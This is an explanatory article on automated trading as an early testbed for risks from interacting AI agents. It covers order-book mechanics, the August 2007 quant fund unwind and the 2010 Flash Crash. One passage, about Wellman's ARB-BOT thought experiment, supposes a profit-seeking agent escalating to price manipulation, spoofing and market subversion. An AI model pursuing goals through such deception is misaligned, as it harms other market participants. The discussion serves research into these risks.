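# Financial markets as an early testbed for the risks of interacting autonomous AI agents

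## How automated markets work and why AI researchers study them

Automated trading, also called algorithmic trading, is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets by computer programs. A person sets up the program, which then chooses the time, price or size of each order without human approval. The New York Stock Exchange began to route orders electronically in the early 1970s, electronic trading networks spread in the 1990s, and by the late 2000s programs did much of the work once done by people on trading floors. Programs from rival firms compete for profit and react to each other's orders within fractions of a second.

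Some AI researchers study these markets because they expect autonomous AI agents to take on more and more tasks and to affect one another. These agents are programs that act on their own to pursue a goal. Financial markets already contain many interacting programs and keep time-stamped records of what each one did, so when a market breaks down, investigators can often work out who sent which order and when.

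### The order book

Most share trading runs through an order book, a trading venue's list of outstanding offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell at stated prices. ESMA (2026), the European Union's financial markets regulator, found that on-book trading made up around 75–80% of share trading volume in the EU between 2022 and 2025. Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. A trader who leaves an order resting in the book supplies liquidity, and a trader who accepts a resting order takes it.

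Suppose the order book for a share holds bids for 300 shares at 100.00, 300 at 99.90 and 400 at 99.50, and someone sends an order to sell 1,000 shares at once. The venue matches the order with the highest bid first, then works down until all 1,000 shares are sold. The seller collects 30,000 + 29,970 + 39,800 = 99,770, or 99.77 a share on average. The last 400 shares sell at 99.50, which is 0.50 below the highest bid when the order arrived. The price falls because one order has used up the bids, even though nothing about the company has changed.

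Now suppose that half of those bids were gone before the order arrived, leaving 150 at 100.00, 150 at 99.90 and 200 at 99.50, and that the next bids were at 98.80. The same 1,000 shares would sell for about 99.29 on average, and the last trade would be 1.20 below the starting price, more than twice as large a drop as before. The damage from a large sale therefore depends heavily on whether other traders, most of which are also programs, keep their bids in the book.

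### What each kind of program does when the price falls

A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares would get a poor price if it sent them all to the market at once. Instead, it uses an execution algorithm, which splits a large order into small pieces and sells them over several hours. How the algorithm responds to a falling price depends on its instructions. A program on a fixed timetable keeps selling at the same pace whatever the price. One with a price limit stops when the price reaches the limit. One that follows trading volume sells faster as the market gets busier, which often happens when prices drop.

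Market makers are the buyers in many of these sales. A market maker quotes both a buying and a selling price and earns the difference, which in the example is 0.10 a share when it buys at 100.00 and sells at 100.10. *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a consultation paper by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how automated firms do this. They place orders at many prices, cancel 90% or more of them, and often leave an order standing for a second or less. When the price falls, such a firm loses money on the shares it has already bought. If its bid at 100.00 bought 300 shares and the price is now 99.50, it has lost 0.50 a share, as much as it earns per share on five successful round trips. The sensible response is to lower its bids, shrink them, sell what it holds, or leave the market.

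Automated trading firms are usually allowed to stop trading when they choose. The specialists who once ran trading on exchange floors had obligations to the market in return for their privileges, and dealers who traded directly with customers had relationships to protect. The SEC noted that the automated firms that largely replaced them had no such obligations and typically no customers who might press them to keep trading in tough conditions. It asked the public whether these firms' orders were phantom liquidity that vanishes when investors most need it, or whether many such firms together produced a fairly stable market. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* reports the defenders' argument that the firms add liquidity and have narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Both accounts can be right, because fair-weather liquidity, which is plentiful in calm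 markets and withdrawn under stress, looks excellent when averaged over a normal year.

Arbitrageurs buy an asset where it is cheap and sell the same or an equivalent asset where it is expensive, which ties the two prices together. The SEC gives the example of an exchange-traded fund, which holds a basket of shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. If the fund's price drops below the value of the basket, an arbitrage program buys the fund and sells the basket. This supports the fund's price but pushes down the prices of the shares in the basket, so a fall in one market spreads to the other. The program needs to make both trades, so it stops when it cannot sell the basket or its price data appears unreliable, and the two prices can then drift apart.

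Trend followers bet that a price will keep moving in the same direction, so they sell during a fall and deepen it. Other traders bet that a price that has strayed from what the asset is worth will return, so they buy during a fall and slow it down. The SEC classed both strategies as directional. It was more worried about programs that look for signs of a large seller and sell first, hoping to buy back more cheaply once the large sale has pushed the price down.

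A fall in price can therefore cause further falls. An execution algorithm sells and uses up bids, and market makers who have just bought lower their quotes or withdraw. The next part of the same order then meets fewer bids and pushes the price down further. Trend followers respond to the drop by selling too, and arbitrageurs spread it to related assets. This is a feedback loop, in which the result of an action prompts more of the same action, and it can happen even when every program is working as its owner intended. On most days it stops early because buyers who think the price is too low step in and market makers return.

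### How much trading is automated

Estimates of how much trading is automated are rough and depend heavily on definitions. Algorithmic trading covers any program that places orders, including one that slowly sells shares for a pension fund. High-frequency trading is narrower and covers firms whose programs trade in milliseconds or less and rarely hold positions overnight. Even this term has no settled definition. The SEC declined to define it in 2010, while reporting that estimates of its share of US stock trading were typically 50% or higher.

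CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's note, summarizes ESMA's study of 100 stocks from nine European countries in May 2013. The study put high-frequency trading at 24% to 43% of the value traded, depending on the method used. The Australian regulator measured 27% in 2015. Investor Daily's *ASIC reports on HFT and dark liquidity* reports that the regulator also found that high-frequency traders there held shares for 52 minutes on average, much longer than their popular image suggests.

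The most recent overall estimate is that algorithms account for 60 to 70% of trades, but this figure is loose. It comes from *AI and the stock market* (2025), a London School of Economics article on the work of doctoral researcher Maximilian Goehmann, which names neither a market nor an original source. *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026) gives a firmer figure for India's National Stock Exchange. Orders from servers that trading firms keep inside the exchange's data centre reached a record 43.4% of share turnover in the financial year that began in April 2026. This is probably the minimum automated share on that exchange, since many trading programs run elsewhere.

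It seems safe to say that programs carry out more than half of share trading in the largest markets, but a more precise figure would be unreliable. Counting only completed trades also understates how much of the activity is automated. A firm that cancels nine in ten of its orders sends far more messages than it makes trades, and other programs react to those messages as well as to the trades.

### Rules, learning and language models

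Market makers and arbitrageurs can run on very different kinds of software. Fixed-rule programs follow instructions, sometimes elaborate ones, that people wrote in advance. Learning programs find their own strategies, often through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes a program more likely to repeat actions that have worked well. Language-model agents are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, that have been given tools and allowed to take a series of actions on their own.

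In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) treats the move from fixed rules to learning as the real break with earlier technology, because learning programs find strategies that the people who deploy them would not have thought of. When ESMA issued guidance for national supervisors in February 2026, it cited the "extended use" of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how far learning has replaced fixed rules, because firms guard their methods closely. The well-documented accidents mainly involve the older, rule-based programs, so their lessons may not fully apply to newer agents.

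### The testbed idea

Michael Wellman, a professor of computer science at the University of Michigan, has argued since at least 2016 that finance is a good place to learn about autonomous agents. Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, a talk at a colloquium on robust and beneficial AI, gave three reasons: finance is a critical part of the economy, it is potentially fragile because prices depend on beliefs and on complicated links between institutions, and it already uses AI. Davey (2017), in *The Financial World of AI*, reports that Wellman wants to study the regulation of present and near-term agents in the hope of learning "some lessons that we can then later apply when the superintelligence comes along", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. This hope assumes that rules which work for trading programs will still fit much more capable systems.

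His talk included a thought experiment about how a harmless goal can lead to harmful behavior. He imagined four versions of a trader called ARB-BOT, all with the single goal of profiting from price differences. The mildest version searches for differences that already exist. The second moves prices on purpose to enlarge them, the third creates new ones by inventing financial instruments or splitting up markets, and the fourth subverts markets maliciously.

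People have already built programs that work at the second level, using a technique called spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts. Wellman showed an example from the UK Financial Conduct Authority's reconstruction of trades by Michael Coscia. Coscia's program bid for 17 lots of a contract at 115.86, then within a quarter of a second added offers to sell 261 lots at slightly higher prices. These offers suggested that the price was about to drop. Others sold him the 17 lots, and the program cancelled all 261 sell offers about 30 milliseconds later. It then ran the manoeuvre in reverse and sold the 17 lots at 115.88. The whole round took 609 milliseconds. A person had chosen this deception, and Wellman asked whether a learning program instructed only to make a profit could discover the same trick unaided.

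Markets can show AI researchers emergent dynamics, meaning behaviour that arises across a population of agents although no single agent was designed to produce it. The self-feeding fall is an example. Goldstein concludes that examining learning programs one at a time is not enough, because each adapts to an environment that consists of the others. A developer who tests a single agent thoroughly may still know little about what a thousand of them will do together.

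Markets also show what happens when agents have correlated objectives. Trading firms pursue the same goal, watch the same prices and often work under similar limits on losses, so their programs can all try to sell at the same moment. Traders call it crowding when many of them hold similar positions or follow similar strategies. Shared mistakes add up across a large population instead of tending to cancel out as independent ones do. Wellman lists the ease of copying a program across assets and exchanges as one difference between algorithms and human traders, and copying makes shared mistakes more likely. Goehmann blamed the Flash Crash, the sudden plunge and recovery of US share prices on 6 May 2010, on "a lot of algorithms with similar settings that were each triggering each other".

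Speed is the easiest of these features to measure. Wellman described a trader in New York who splits an order among several exchanges. The first piece reaches an exchange in Weehawken, New Jersey, where high-frequency firms see it and race the remaining pieces to the exchanges in Mahwah and Carteret. The race lasts about 200 microseconds. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, more than a thousand times as long, so people can supervise the race only through limits set beforehand. Wellman proposed changing the market rather than the traders. In his call market, the venue collects orders, keeps them hidden and matches them together once a second, so arriving a few microseconds early gains nothing.

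The secrecy of trading firms makes automated markets harder to study than the abundance of records might suggest. Investigators with legal powers can trace an order to its owner, but academics mostly cannot see which program did what, let alone its code. Wellman's group therefore builds artificial markets. The researchers write a range of plausible trading strategies, have simulated traders use them against each other, and look for combinations in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy on the list. Wellman acknowledges that the results are sensitive to how the researchers specify the agents' behaviour. Still, one finding bears on AI agents generally. In the simulated markets, a spoofing program could exploit traders who learned from others' orders, and could move the price by doing so.

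## August 2007: similar funds sell at the same time

Between 7 and 9 August 2007, a group of hedge funds that picked shares by computer model suffered unprecedented losses, although US share indexes rose on the first two of those days. The most widely cited explanation is crowding, meaning that many funds held similar positions and cut them at the same time. Nobody has traced the losses to a faulty program, and trading speed seems to have mattered little.

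Hedge funds are private investment pools for institutions and wealthy people. Most of the worst-hit funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold an equal value of others short. A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back later for less. If the whole market falls, a market-neutral fund loses on the shares it owns but gains about as much on those it sold short, so its profit depends on how the first group performs relative to the second.

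On Thursday 9 August the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 2.95%, and the funds' losses continued. On Friday prices largely moved back. The Wall Street Journal reported that one fund at Highbridge Capital Management was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and that a Goldman Sachs fund had lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one move of that size should practically never happen if the risk estimate is right, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

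### A simulated fund

The funds did not publish their trades, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy that resembled the funds' strategies (*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, 2007). Both worked at MIT, and Lo was also chief scientific officer of AlphaSimplex, an investment firm.

Their contrarian strategy buys shares that did worse than average the previous day and sells short those that did better. With N shares, the position in share i is −(1/N) × (Rᵢ − Rₘ), where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and Rₘ is the average return. If the average share fell 1%, the strategy buys twice as much of a share that fell 5% as of one that fell 3%. Like a market maker, it makes money when prices bounce back. It loses money when the shares it bought keep falling. This is likely when somebody is selling a large portfolio over several days, so an unusual loss is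 a sign of mass selling.

Khandani and Lo simulated the strategy on US shares from January 1995 to August 2007. They ignored trading costs, so the profits are unrealistic, but the simulation can still show how unusual one week was. They also estimated the results for a fund with 8:1 leverage, meaning that the total value of its bought and short positions was eight times the fund's own money.

| Day | Simulated return at 2:1 | Simulated return at 8:1 |
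|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 2:1 leverage, the three-day loss was 6.85%. The strategy's daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of 0.52%, so this was a 7.6-standard-deviation loss if daily returns are independent. Over the whole week, the strategy lost only 0.43%.

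A fund's result for the week therefore depended heavily on whether it cut its positions on Wednesday and Thursday night. Suppose a fund with 8:1 leverage began Tuesday with $100 of its own money. On the simulated returns, it would have finished Friday with about $96 if it had kept its positions the same size all week, or about $93 if it had cut them back to 8:1 every evening. If it had also closed everything on Thursday night, it would have finished with $75.

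### How a loss forces a sale

A fund with 8:1 leverage and $100 of its own money has $800 of positions. If those positions lose 1%, the fund has $92 of its own money and $792 of positions, so its leverage rises to about 8.6:1. To get back to 8:1, it must cut its positions by $56, to $736. A market-neutral fund would do this by selling about $28 of the shares it owns and buying back about $28 of those it has sold short.

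The forced sale is seven times the loss because the fund must reduce its positions by 8 for every 1 of its own money it loses, and the price fall has already reduced them by 1. The required sale grows quickly with leverage. After the same 1% fall, a fund with the same capital would have to sell 12 at 4:1 leverage and only 2 at 2:1.

Selling also lowers the value of what the fund still holds. If selling the 56 pushes the remaining 736 down by more than 1%, the fund's leverage ends up higher than before the sale. *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (2012) contains a general version of this calculation, in which the effect on the price grows with the square root of the amount sold, so selling a quarter of a position moves the price half as far as selling all of it. Much of the price drop comes early, while the fund still owns most of the position, and leverage generally rises as the fund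 sells.

Suppose that five funds like this one hold the same shares, and that each sale of 56 lowers the shares' value by 0.1%. After an initial 1% fall, the five funds together sell 280, which causes a further fall of 0.5%. They then sell about half as much as before, and so on, until the total fall is roughly 2%. With ten funds following the same cautious rule, each round of selling causes a fall about as large as the one before, and the process stops only when outside buyers step in or the funds have little left to sell. *Suffocating Fire Sales* (2020) models the same process for a whole financial system, with banks, insurers and funds that may each have a different rule for how much to sell after a loss.

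### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo think something similar happened in August 2007. Their "unwind hypothesis" is that somebody sold off one or more large market-neutral portfolios on 7 and 8 August. The simulated fund with 8:1 leverage lost nearly 5% on Tuesday 7 August, although there was no significant market news. Share indexes rose in the US and abroad, so the seller was probably not an ordinary fund that mostly owned shares.

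The seller's identity and motive are unknown. Khandani and Lo suspect it was a bank's trading desk or a multi-strategy fund that had lost money on US mortgages in July. It may have sold shares because they were easier to sell than mortgage investments. Funds usually take several business days after the end of a month to value their holdings, so managers may have first faced July's losses that week.

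These sales would have lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. The losses fit this account. When Khandani and Lo sorted companies into ten groups by size, the three-day loss was 9.33% in the fourth-smallest group, against 6.85% for all shares. Large quantitative funds probably favoured mid-sized companies, because the smallest were hard to trade in bulk and the largest offered little profit.

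Other funds probably cut their positions before Thursday's opening, by choice or because they had broken limits set by their lenders. Khandani and Lo call this "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", because so many funds did it at the same time. Friday's rebound is the best evidence that the price moves came from selling pressure. If investors had learned something new about the companies, prices would probably have stayed where they were.

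Khandani and Lo use a thought experiment to show that the strategy need not have been at fault. In it, several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, all the others lose money, whether or not the strategy was sound.

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo returned to the episode with records of individual trades. They built five portfolios from measures that quantitative funds commonly use. Three of the measures look for shares that are cheap relative to a company's assets, earnings or cash flow, and two look for rising share prices or earnings. The three portfolios based on cheapness had been losing value since early July. In late July, shares that ranked very high or very low on the five measures began to trade unusually heavily. The heavy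 trading at both extremes suggests that funds were closing positions, whereas the losses alone could mean that investors had lost interest in cheap shares.

The trade records put the start of the episode several weeks earlier. During July it had become much harder to trade without moving prices. Khandani and Lo estimated that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. They also found signs of a brief burst of selling between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and of a longer one from the opening on 6 August until about 1 p.m.

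Khandani and Lo also concluded that market makers had made matters worse. A version of the contrarian strategy that traded every five minutes lost small amounts on 6 and 7 August and far more on the 8th. They suspect that high-frequency hedge funds, which had no obligation to keep trading, saw how much selling was still to come and pulled out. Traders who stayed and could wait did very well, as contrarian positions opened on 8 August and held for five days returned 8.2% before leverage.

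### Why the funds were so alike

Khandani and Lo give three reasons why funds might act together. The first is that funds searching the same price and company records tend to find the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do well. Many funds also used risk models from the same few suppliers, including MSCI Barra, Northfield and APT, which made their portfolios more alike. Traders who rely on the same language model could end up alike for a similar reason.

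Shared objectives are a second reason. The funds' investors expected high returns, but competition was reducing them. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. To match its 1998 return at 2:1 leverage, it would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007. A manager who borrowed less would have underperformed competitors and might have lost clients, so each had a reason to keep borrowing even if all of them would have been safer with less. Heavy borrowing makes funds with this goal fragile even if they own quite different shares.

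Lenders limit how much funds can borrow, and funds have their own rules for cutting positions after a loss. If many funds work under similar limits, one fall in prices can force them all to sell at once. Risk models based on past price swings made this worse, because several calm years had made high leverage look safe. The models also could not account for the risk that other funds would sell the same shares.

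It is hard to tell which of these causes matters most. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) proposes a test that compares shared signals with leverage. If AI-driven investors make the same mistakes because they receive similar signals, their results should be about as spread out in a crisis as in calm times. If leverage is the main problem, the spread should widen as investors sell at different speeds. The paper applies this test to filings from 10,957 institutional managers. Under stress, the spread was 1.08 times as wide among AI-driven managers, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and 1.41 times as wide among human-driven managers. This is only weak evidence for shared signals, because the filings are quarterly and cover few crises. An episode as short as August 2007 could begin and end between two filings.

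### Other explanations

Alternatively, nobody may have been forced to sell at first. Several managers may have separately decided in early August to borrow less because of the trouble in mortgage markets, without realizing how many others held the same shares. Khandani and Lo say that they can't distinguish this from a forced sale. Stricter rules for lenders might prevent a forced sale but would do little to stop several cautious managers from making the same choice.

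Another possibility is that the strategies had stopped working. Their profits had been shrinking for years, which gives this some support, but it doesn't explain why prices recovered so sharply on Friday. A third possibility is that worries about credit hurt cheap shares in particular, because many cheap companies are in financial difficulty. This could account for some of July's slow losses, but it poorly explains three days of extreme losses followed by a rebound.

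A rapid sell-off of similar portfolios, whether forced or voluntary, seems the most likely explanation, but all the evidence for it is indirect. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading histories or their lenders' records, and they tell readers to be sceptical. Their simulated strategy is also much simpler than anything a large fund would run.

### Crowding since 2025

Quantitative funds have had several milder episodes recently. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) examines 1 June to 25 July 2025, when such funds lost about 4.2% by a Goldman Sachs estimate while US shares rose by around 8%. Heavily shorted shares did especially well, which hurt investors betting against them. MSCI also found that shares at the extremes of several common measures had begun to move together less, a sign that investors were leaving crowded positions. MSCI did not know what the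 funds held, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells crowding measures to investors.

The losses in 2025 built up steadily over almost two months, unlike the three-day collapse of 2007. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that funds recovered around 30% of their July losses in the last week of that month.

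Quantitative funds had a similar setback in the summer of 2026. Mackenzie and Cooper's Reuters report, *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, cites a Goldman Sachs note that put the funds' gains for the year at 10.8% in early July, down from 14.4% on 22 June. Goldman blamed crowded trades in volatile markets. Chinese quantitative funds also lost money in 2026 as popular trades unwound, and Hedgeweek links the severity of those losses to the large sums investors had put into the funds in 2025.

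Human stock pickers lost money too, 2.2% over the same weeks according to Goldman. Institutional Investor reports that an index of hedge funds specializing in technology, media and telecommunications fell roughly 10% in July 2026 as a crowded bet on AI companies reversed. Crowding doesn't require automated traders. None of these reports shows that one fund's forced sales set off another's. To establish that, investigators would need the position records that funds and their lenders keep private.

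## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. More than 300 individual shares and funds fell much further, and some traded for a penny. The selling of August 2007 lasted days, and researchers had to infer it from a simulated fund. For the 2010 crash, investigators had a time-stamped record of every futures trade and the account behind it, but they still disagree about the cause.

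The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, jointly investigated the crash. Their staffs published a report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, on 30 September 2010. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, reprints the report's executive summary and the New York Times's coverage.

### A nervous afternoon

The crash began in the futures market. A futures contract fixes a price now for a deal settled later. The E-mini S&P 500 contract tracks the S&P 500 index and was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors use it to bet on the whole US market, or to protect against a fall, without trading hundreds of separate shares. All E-mini trading takes place in one electronic order book at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

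Investors were already worried about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, before the sale began, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5%, and the bids in the E-mini order book had shrunk by more than half, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The order was larger than all the bids then in the order book combined. Regulators did not name the company, but officials told the New York Times that it was Waddell & Reed.

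The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no price limit or timetable. On 6 May it sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that also took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

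### From 2:32 to the five-second pause

High-frequency traders probably bought the first batches, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought contracts while selling shares or index funds, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to cut their holdings, and the E-mini fell by about 3% in four minutes.

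Too few investors wanted to buy and hold. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this the "hot potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds, and buy orders in the order book shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

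At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It triggers when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini more than 6 index points, about 0.6% at the time. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price has dropped to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders but cannot trade. An auction like the one at the start of each day then reopens the market.

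When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the plunge. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing supports this explanation, but nobody knows how much further the price would have fallen without the pause.

### How a volume target speeds itself up

A 9% volume target is meant to keep a large seller small relative to the market. This works if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. On 6 May, much of the trading came from programs trading the same contracts with each other. The algorithm sold faster in response, although long-term buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed all the contracts it had already sold. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an economics blog post, attributes the crash to this feedback loop.

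A simple model shows how strong the loop can be. Let B be the number of contracts other traders would trade each minute without the algorithm. Let m be the number of trades each contract sold by the algorithm sets off, including the original sale. If the algorithm sells to one high-frequency trader, who sells to another, who sells to a pension fund that keeps the contract, m is 3. If the algorithm sells s contracts in one minute, total volume that minute is B + m × s, and the algorithm sells 0.09 × (B + m × s) contracts the next minute.

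When m is below about 11, the algorithm's sales settle at 0.09 × B / (1 − 0.09 × m) contracts a minute. At higher values of m, sales keep growing until the order is finished or something stops the market. The table uses a B of 6,000, which is close to the E-mini's average volume per minute over the previous three days.

| Trades set off by each contract sold (m) | Contracts sold per minute once sales settle | Time to sell 75,000 |
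|---|---|---|
| 1 | 593 | about 127 minutes |
| 5 | 982 | about 77 minutes |
| 8 | 1,929 | about 41 minutes |
| 10 | 5,400 | about 22 minutes |

The same instruction can therefore produce a two-hour sale or a 20-minute one, depending on what other programs do with the contracts. The model shows why the seller could not have predicted the algorithm's speed from its settings alone. It does not show that m was 10 on 6 May, because it leaves out prices and other people were already trading much more than usual that day.

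Volume from the hot-potato trading also raised the algorithm's sales target. The 27,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds would have added about 2,400 to its sales over the next minute.

### Shares at a penny and at $100,000

While the futures recovered, many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms that normally supply bids and offers had systems that automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, giving staff time to decide whether it was safe to continue.

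Trading firms had several reasons to hesitate. The prices might have been errors, and some data was late. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., New York Stock Exchange quotes in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 or more seconds late. Firms also feared that exchanges would later cancel some trades, which could leave a firm that had bought one asset and sold a matching one with only half of its position. Some suspected a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

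Some firms kept trading but placed smaller orders or offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could follow only some of the shares. As in 2007, a precaution that made sense for each firm did great damage when many took it at once.

Meanwhile, falling prices set off many small investors' stop orders. Firms that usually fill such customers' orders themselves began sending most of them to the exchanges, which added to the sell orders there when few bids were left.

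Some of these orders were filled at stub quotes, which are prices that nobody is expected to accept, such as a bid of one cent or an offer of $100,000. Market makers had to keep a bid and an offer in the book at all times, even when they did not want to trade, so they, or the exchanges on their behalf, posted stub quotes. If a one-cent stub quote is the only bid left, someone who sells 1,000 shares worth $40 each at the best available price receives $10 instead of $40,000.

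Only a small share of trades took place at the worst prices. About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., and more than 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, cancelled every trade at a price 60% or more away from its 2:40 level, which came to more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Someone who had sold a $40 share at $15 got it back, but someone who had sold at $20 did not.

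CME Group called for an end to stub quotes and for uniform rules, set in advance, on which trades to cancel. The SEC had already begun to introduce circuit breakers for individual shares.

### What the account records show

The most detailed study of the futures market during the crash is *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The paper uses confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side and which side had accepted a resting order. The records left out orders that never traded.

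More than 15,000 accounts traded on 6 May. The researchers defined intermediaries as accounts that bought and sold all day but kept very small holdings relative to their trading. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They assigned accounts to these groups based on their trading on 3–5 May, so an account that behaved unusually on 6 May stayed in its group.

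They classified the other accounts by their trading each day. Fundamental Buyers and Sellers traded at least ten contracts and ended the day with a net position of at least 15% of their volume. Small Traders traded fewer than ten contracts. The rest were Opportunistic Traders, who probably included many arbitrageurs.

| Group | Accounts, 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
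|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market Makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental Buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental Sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic Traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small Traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.25% |

High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and Market Makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. To absorb that excess, High Frequency Traders and Market Makers would have had to hold many times their usual amount. Opportunistic Traders bought most of it, probably because the arbitrageurs among them could sell shares at the same time.

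Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether intermediaries behaved differently as prices fell. For each second, they related the change in a group's holdings to its holdings a second earlier and to price changes in that second and the previous 20. They then checked whether this relationship was different during the period between 2:32 p.m. and the pause.

Outside the crash, when the price fell by one tick (0.25 index points), High Frequency Traders sold about 31 contracts in the same second and Market Makers bought about 15. As prices fell during the crash, High Frequency Traders kept to this pattern, but Market Makers nearly stopped buying in the same second as a price drop and sold about 11 contracts a second later. Some of their buying came several seconds after that, so the researchers describe the change as a delay.

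The result for High Frequency Traders is weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour than is often assumed. The estimated change in their same-second response to price moves was 1.3 contracts, with a standard error of about 7. This rules out a halving of the usual response but not a change of a third. Price moves also explain only about 2% of the second-by-second changes in this group's holdings, so the test leaves out much of what these traders did.

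Keeping to a steady trading pattern did not necessarily help during the crash, because High Frequency Traders normally sold as the price fell and continued to do so.

### Four explanations

The regulators concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price moves in a stressed market, especially if the algorithm ignores price. The speed of the mutual fund's sale and the size of its order compared with the bids support this conclusion. The regulators did not call the order the sole cause of the crash, however. The fund was by far the best-documented seller, but its algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., less than half of the more than 80,000 net sold by all fundamental sellers together.

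Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that Eric Hunsader, chief executive of the data firm Nanex, called the fund's algorithm a red herring. Nanex argued that the algorithm never accepted other traders' bids and only placed offers for others to take. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen that contradicts this, finding that about half of the sell orders were instructed to trade at the best available price.

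Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down. If so, the seller lost the arbitrageurs, who were among its most willing buyers.

CME Group disputed the weight that the regulators gave to one customer's order, and the regulators' own figures partly support its objection. The order made up about 1.5% of E-mini volume that day. The algorithm also sold its last 40,000 contracts between 2:45 and about 2:51 p.m., while the price was rising. It sold roughly 7,000 contracts a minute in that period, compared with about 2,700 a minute while the price was falling.

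The sale therefore can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers. The order could still have contributed, because selling that a market absorbs easily once buyers have returned can do great damage while they are absent. CME Group also had an interest in defending its market.

**Order-flow toxicity.** David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara looked for warning signs before the sale. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, because the price then tends to move against them. Researchers call these traders' orders toxic. The three proposed a measure of toxicity called VPIN, which divides trading into blocks of equal volume, finds the gap between buyer-initiated and seller-initiated volume in each block, and averages the gaps as a share of block size. In a block of 50,000 contracts, if sellers initiate 35,000 and buyers 15,000, the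 gap as a share of block size is 20,000 / 50,000 = 0.4.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormally high readings of VPIN, their measure of informed trading, in the hours before the crash. On this account, market makers were already losing to better-informed traders and had reason to leave. The fall in the E-mini's bids before 2:32 p.m. is consistent with this, although market makers might also have cut their bids because prices had become more volatile.

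The economists Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found that VPIN peaked after the crash rather than before it, and that much of its apparent power to predict volatility came from its mechanical link to trading volume. If they are right, VPIN would have been of little use as a warning that afternoon.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing the E-mini on many days, including the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His program placed large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them as the price changed, so that they were unlikely to trade. The authorities said his orders added to the imbalance in the order book, but they did not claim that he alone caused the crash.

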